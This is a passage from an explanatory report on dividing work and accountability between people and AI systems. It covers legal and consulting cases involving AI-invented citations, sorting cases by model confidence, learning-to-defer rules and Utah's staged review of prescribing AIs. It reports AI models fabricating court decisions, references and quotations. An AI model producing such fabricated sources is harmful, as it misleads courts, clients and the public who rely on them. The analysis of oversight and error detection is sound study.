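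Experts also divide blame between themselves and the AI, and what their employer calls the AI can influence how they do so. Boston Consulting Group's experiment with an AI "employee" suggested this, but *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own account, is more qualified than Fortune's. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. In the experiment, managers reviewed five documents containing deliberate errors. Across the whole sample, the "employee" label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes.

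The effects appeared among managers whose employers already listed AI on their organisation charts. When these managers thought an AI employee rather than an AI tool had produced the documents, they assigned about 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. They also caught about 16% fewer errors and were 44% more likely to ask for another review. Wiles and colleagues argue that the label changes behaviour only where the organisation treats it as real. One manager told the researchers about an AI agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people at the manager's organisation say "Kevin made a mistake", according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. A person still has to answer for the mistake, because an employer cannot discipline an AI agent.

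The subgroup was fairly small. The magazine Success reports that 813 responses counted as reliable. If 23% of those came from organisations with AI on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each of the three labels. These organisations also tended to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, which may explain why their managers reacted differently. Still, the researchers assigned the labels at random, and the result gives such companies a reason to be careful about giving software job titles.

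### Lawyers and consultants who had to answer

Lawyers make a good test of individual accountability because a lawyer who signs a court document vouches for it personally. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. They stood by the citations after the other side couldn't find them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whom ChatGPT had named as authors of the invented decisions.

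The case did well on the three tests. The lawyers had to explain themselves in court, and their opponents could challenge the brief. The penalty fell on people with real control, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in minutes. The case also got worldwide publicity, so other lawyers had fair warning.

By late 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions around the world that dealt with AI-invented material. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in Alabama, the judge observed that fines and public embarrassment were evidently not an effective deterrent. She removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, another had signed the documents, and the third was responsible for supervising the work. She therefore did not place all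 the blame on the lawyer who had used ChatGPT.

Sanctions may have prevented some cases even though the total grew. Far more people were using AI by 2025, judges and opponents had learned to look for invented citations, and many offenders were representing themselves and had no licence to lose. Nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the fines. But the cases do show that having a named, fully responsible professional isn't enough to keep such errors out of court.

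The consultancy Deloitte had to answer for errors in a report that the Australian government published in 2025. The government had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which covered its system for penalising welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. It contained several references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a version of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It did not say publicly that AI had caused the errors, and the government department said the recommendations still stood.

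Here too, someone with control paid, though a partial refund is a small cost for a firm of Deloitte's size. The weak point was detection, since neither the firm's reviewers nor the client caught the errors, which came to light because an outsider happened to know the field. The Australian report was also not a one-off. A month after news of the refund, journalists in Canada reported false citations in a health care staffing plan that Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The province had received that plan months before the refund, so we can't tell from this case whether the refund changed anything.

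Invented references are about the easiest AI error to prove, because a reader only has to look for the source. The rejected applicant has no such way to check a decision. If accountability after the fact has not prevented invented references, employers have little reason to expect it to prevent hiring errors that applicants can't see.

### Has anyone measured accountability?

Most of the experiments treat accountability as a cause. Researchers make some people accountable and measure whether they check more or decide better. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered trial due to end in December 2027, does the same by varying whether people forecasting product demand are accountable for an AI's errors.

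Wiles and colleagues come closest to treating accountability as an outcome, because they asked managers whom they held responsible. But they changed the AI's label, not the team's structure, and feeling responsible is different from being obliged to explain a decision or bear the consequences. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) cites evidence that the structure of joint decisions can change how observers divide fault, but this evidence also concerns perceptions. No study seems to have compared team structures by whether the people affected got a true explanation, whether wrong decisions were reversed, or whether the consequences reached someone with control.

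Organisations may be giving researchers little to compare. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?* describes a review of efforts to make AI fair and accountable in health care and social media. Many of these efforts set out principles and technical measures, but fewer changed the organisation's structure or how it handled incidents.

An employer could start by checking how it handled complaints from rejected applicants. Suppose an independent panel reviews 100 who asked for a second look and decides, without seeing the scores, which of them should have had an interview. If the panel picks 30 and the company had reversed its decision for only 2 of those, applicants can't really challenge a decision by complaining. The company could repeat the check with a recruiter who is free to ignore the cut-off, and see whether the recruiter reverses more of the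 rejections the panel disagrees with.

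## Which ways of organising the team improve results?

Sorting cases by how confident the AI is, so that people handle only the uncertain ones, is the best-tested improvement on having an expert review everything. Researchers have also tested whether experts should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, but the results are less clear. There is much less evidence for joint training or for loosening oversight in stages.

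### Sorting cases by the AI's confidence

The Swedish screening trial sorted mammograms by risk score, and the 2026 meta-analysis found that dividing the labour was associated with better results. Neither shows which cases should go to the AI and which to the experts. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a method for dividing the cases and tests the resulting division on the task of judging whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true.

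The method has four steps:

1. Correct the AI's probabilities. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. If it gave a group of statements an 80% chance of being true and only 70% of them were, the researchers replaced the 80% with 70%.
2. Measure how often people are right at each probability. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's probability, could search the web and earned a bonus for correct answers.
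3. Compare people with the AI. If the AI gives a statement an 81% chance of being true, answering "true" will be right 81% of the time. People who saw that figure were right about 79% of the time. At 50% the AI can only guess, but people were right 62% of the time.
4. Give each case to whichever does better. The AI decides when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the rest.

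In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants each worked under five arrangements in random order. The table shows the results scaled to 1,000 statements, along with the score the AI would have got by itself.

| Arrangement | Correct | People's time |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 689 | 13.4 hours |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 723 | 12.4 hours |
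| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 725 | 12.4 hours |
| AI decides everything | 733 | None |
| Sorted, people don't see the AI's probability | 747 | 4.5 hours |
| Sorted, people see the AI's probability | 749 | 5.6 hours |

Sorting gave 26 more correct answers than letting people decide everything with the AI's help, and took less than half as much of their time. Once the cases were sorted, showing people the AI's probability added only 2 correct answers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). This makes sense, because a probability near 50% gives people little information.

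The gain from sorting is easier to see if we separate the two kinds of case. About 455 of every 1,000 statements fall in the uncertain range. If people get 64% of those right, as the first stage suggests, the totals divide up roughly like this:

| | 455 uncertain | 545 confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides | 275 | 458 | 733 |
| People decide and see the probability | 291 | 432 | 723 |
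| Sorted | 291 | 458 | 749 |

People added 16 correct answers on statements the AI was uncertain about but lost 26 on those it was confident about, where copying the AI would have worked better. They also tried less hard when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it was certain was true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true. This drop in effort did little harm to the quality of their own information, but trusting that information too much was a bigger problem. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

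Where the law or an employer requires a person to make every decision, showing people the AI's probability is still worthwhile, since it raised the total from 689 to 723. People in the three-signal arrangement saw only 24%, 57% or 81% and did just as well as those who saw the exact figure, so a display with three levels, like a traffic light, might be enough.

The participants were members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might help more with the uncertain statements. An older study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, suggests that sorting can also work with experts. The AI decided more than half of the cases and passed those it was unsure about to a group of radiologists. The combination was more accurate than either the radiologists or the AI alone.

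People add less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web search, Sol gets 86.4% of the statements right by itself. The best rule would then send people 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%, and their work would raise accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points instead of 2.3. If people decided every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than if Sol worked alone.

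This is a projection that assumes people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. It may still overstate how well people do compared with Sol, because when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

### Teaching a system when to defer

An AI's confidence doesn't show whether an expert would do better. If the AI is right about 60% of very blurred scans and the radiologist about 55%, passing those scans to her wastes her time and lowers accuracy. "Learning to defer" methods estimate how likely the AI and the expert each are to be right. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train a model jointly to make predictions and to decide when to defer.

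Developers need past cases for which they know the expert's answer and the correct one. From these, the system learns to estimate a(x), the chance that the AI is right about a case with features x, and h(x), the chance that the expert is right. It passes the case to the expert when:

h(x) − c > a(x)

Here c is the gain in accuracy that would justify using her time. If c is 0.05, she gets the case only when her chance of being right is more than 5 percentage points higher than the AI's.

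CoDoC, a system for medical diagnosis, uses the AI's confidence scores to choose whether to rely on the AI or defer to a clinician, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. The study's own system judges how badly a patient's liver is scarred. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, while the model was better at the early stages. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

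These systems depend on a good estimate of the expert's accuracy. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 95% of 700 clear scans and 70% of 300 blurred ones. Based on past records, the hospital estimates that its radiologist gets 80% of blurred scans right, so she receives all 300. The hospital expects 665 + 240 = 905 correct diagnoses. If she actually gets only 65% of the blurred scans right, the total is 665 + 195 = 860. The AI alone would have made 665 + 210 = 875 correct diagnoses, 15 more than it did with the radiologist.

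The estimate can be wrong if it assumes that experts perform equally well whatever mix of cases they receive. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested this assumption in a user study and found that people whose cases mostly belonged to one class were less accurate on that class. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one, perhaps because they felt that the same answer could not be right again. A radiologist who receives mostly diseased scans, for example, might start to doubt her correct diagnoses. The study suggests warning people that their cases may be unbalanced.

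Measuring people's accuracy without AI can also mislead. In the fact-checking experiment, people working without AI correctly judged 61% of the statements that the AI considered probably false. The figure was 73% for people who received a signal that these statements were probably false. A system trained only on the first figure would underestimate how accurate people can be with help. An expert's accuracy can also change with experience or fatigue, and several recent papers study such changes, including *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

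Even a perfect estimate can't help when the expert and the AI each have only half of the information needed. Suppose a patient needs treatment only if exactly one of two tests is positive, the doctor has seen one result, and the AI has seen the other. If each test is positive half the time, the doctor and the AI can each only guess, and no rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%. Combining the two results gives the right answer every time. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses a mathematical example of this kind to argue that a system should sometimes ask the expert for information rather than hand over the decision.

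How much that would help depends on the task. In the fact-checking experiment, a formula that best combined people's judgements with the AI's probabilities scored 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for simple sorting. It would probably help more in medicine, where the patient's history often contains information the software lacks.

### Should the expert judge first?

Experts are usually asked to commit to an answer first to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first opinion they see. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the trial in which 70 doctors worked with a specially instructed GPT-4, discusses this risk. But the trial did not show that judging first improves results. Doctors who gave their own opinion first scored slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance.

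Experts who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer may anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians answered first and then usually kept their answers when those were wrong. If the AI is more accurate than the expert, judging first favours the weaker opinion. It makes more sense when the expert is more accurate, or when a wrong suggestion from the AI could do serious harm. It also gives the organisation a record of the expert's unaided answers, which it needs to find out whether the expert is improving on the AI or losing skill.

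An expert who reaches her own answer before seeing the AI's takes longer, because she has to do the whole task before she gets any help. Suppose a diagnosis takes ten minutes and comparing it with the AI's takes three. If she does both for every patient, each case takes 13 minutes. If the software shows her its opinion only when the two disagree, and they disagree in a fifth of cases, the average is 10.6 minutes. The "safety net" in Germany's screening software worked in a similar way. However, nobody looks again at cases where the expert and the AI made the same mistake.

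Another option is to keep the opinions separate and bring in a third reader for disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested this on photographs of the back of the eye. An AI paired with one human needed much less human reading than two human readers did, and was about as accurate in some settings. This saves work only where two experts would otherwise read every image.

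There is less evidence that asking the AI for reasons improves results. A reason gives the expert something to check, but checking takes time and a persuasive reason can be wrong. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) divided fact-checking into steps so that people could inspect the AI's intermediate work and supporting documents. The 233 participants put some effort into this, but averaged 66% across all versions of the experiment, while the AI alone scored 70%. Letting people inspect the reasoning was therefore not enough to produce synergy, though the average doesn't show whether the steps helped compared with a bare answer.

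### Training and practice

Few studies have tested training directly, and their results differ. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group did no better on the difficult task after a short course on prompting, and may have done worse. In a flight simulation, people who learned about automation bias did better than those who were only prompted to check. The content of the training may explain the difference, since a prompting course teaches people to get more out of the AI while a lesson on automation bias teaches them when to doubt it, but the tasks and participants also differed.

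Practice may help more when people get feedback. Berger and colleagues found that experiments with feedback had better average results, but in the fact-checking experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each of 30 or 40 statements and still trusted their own judgement too much. They got faster with practice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Everyone received feedback, so people might have done even worse without it, and 40 statements is very little practice compared with a year at work.

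Training also has to correct the right mistake, and that differs between groups. Agarwal and colleagues compared their fact-checkers with the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, using the model from that experiment:

| | Weight on own evidence | Weight on the AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 |
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Public, checking facts | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The radiologists weighed their own evidence about right but gave too little weight to the AI's. The fact-checkers mainly gave too much weight to their own. If a fact-checker's own evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, a weight of 1.6 turns that into about 9 to 1, so she feels 90% sure when she should feel 80% sure. When the researchers removed this overconfidence from their model, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the neglect of the AI added only 0.1. Training would therefore need to address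 overconfidence in fact-checkers and neglect of the AI in radiologists.

An employer can find out which problem its staff have by recording how sure they are before and after they see the AI's answer. To test whether training based on this diagnosis improves decisions, researchers could give some staff the course that matches their problem and others the wrong one.

### Oversight that loosens in stages

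Some regulators now give AI more independence as it shows that it can be trusted, much as new drivers and junior doctors gain theirs. In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

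If a share p of prescriptions is wrong and the physician recognises every error she sees, the chance that such a review of n prescriptions finds at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If she checks 20 prescriptions a week in the third stage, her chance of finding at least one error in a given week is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

| True error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One week's sample of 20 |
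|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99% | 64% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2% |

With 100 patients, the first stage would almost certainly reveal an AI that got 5% of prescriptions wrong, but if the error rate were 1%, it would find no errors more than a third of the time. If the physician found no errors among the 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could be about 0.6%. These are 95% upper limits, roughly equal to 3 divided by the number of patients reviewed. A limit of 0.6% may be low enough for a skin cream, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

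Physicians also miss errors. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and this physician notices only half of the errors, her chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 patients falls from 63% to 39%. She may well become less attentive after approving dozens of correct prescriptions in a row. In the second stage, a review can detect a mistake but no longer prevent it. At the same error rate, about 4 of those 400 patients would already have received a wrong prescription.

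The weekly sample is meant for a harder task, detecting whether the AI gets worse, for example after an update. If the error rate rose from 1% to 3%, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors in more than half of all weeks. Nolla could improve its chances of detecting the change, without more work for the physician, by drawing most of the sample from cases where the AI was least certain and a few at random to catch mistakes it made with confidence.

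Utah began with a different company, Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors in those 1,250 cases, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.24%. A larger sample is sensible because these drugs can do more harm than an acne cream. However, renewing a doctor's prescription is easier than choosing a new one.

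According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with one another, and the AI was generally too cautious. This is encouraging, but the reviewers and the AI can agree and both be wrong, and a renewal that looks correct on paper can still harm a patient later. The state's medical board worried that the AI would authorise refills without enough oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians were still approving every refill.

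Staged review at least comes with clear responsibility. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to monitor the system and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The twelve-month pilot tests whether this AI prescribes safely, but not whether loosening oversight after 100 and 500 patients works better than loosening it after 1,000, or after a set number of weeks without an error.

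### A framework for the whole team

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, try to fit measures like these into one account. They start from research on collective intelligence, which holds that a group must reason, remember and pay attention together. An AI can do part of all three by pointing out contradictions in an argument, retrieving a decision from five years ago or monitoring a stream of data continuously. People contribute context and values and bear the responsibility. A fourth element, governance, determines who does what and when someone else has to step in.

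The framework turns this into five principles. Suppose a bank applies them to loan applications:

| Principle | At the bank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Define goals and constraints | Managers decide what counts as a good loan and what the AI may not do | Case studies |
| Build shared knowledge | Staff and AI use the same record of past decisions and their reasons | Proposed |
| Direct attention and questioning | The AI flags odd applications, and staff question its answers | Tested in part, with mixed results |
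| Divide roles | The AI scores every application, and loan officers decide borderline ones | Experiments and medical trials |
| Train and evaluate | Staff practise with the AI and review mistakes together | Few direct tests |

Dividing roles has by far the best support. The framework's example of loan officers who handle borderline cases is close to the arrangement that performed best in the fact-checking experiment. The case for clear goals comes from projects like Weave's scheduling tool, which failed when nobody had settled what a good schedule was. Directing attention has mixed support. In Kenya's clinics, for example, the AI's warnings improved treatment plans, but clinicians often ignored good advice. Reviewing mistakes together resembles Seth and Edmondson's advice to agree in advance on how to handle AI failures, which also still needs testing.

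Gonzalez and colleagues present no new data, and they acknowledge that much of the existing evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and prototypes. Their framework is useful as a checklist, but nobody has compared a team that follows all five principles with one that follows only the best-supported principle, sorting cases, so following all five might work no better.

Two of the framework's aims can also conflict. It recommends that people keep the final say at critical points, partly because an AI can't bear responsibility. In the fact-checking experiment, giving people the final say on every statement led to 26 fewer correct answers per 1,000. A bank might accept such a loss so that an officer can explain each refusal, or it might let the AI decide the clear cases and put a named manager in charge of the rule and of appeals. Gonzalez and colleagues leave such trade-offs to the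 people who set the team's goals.
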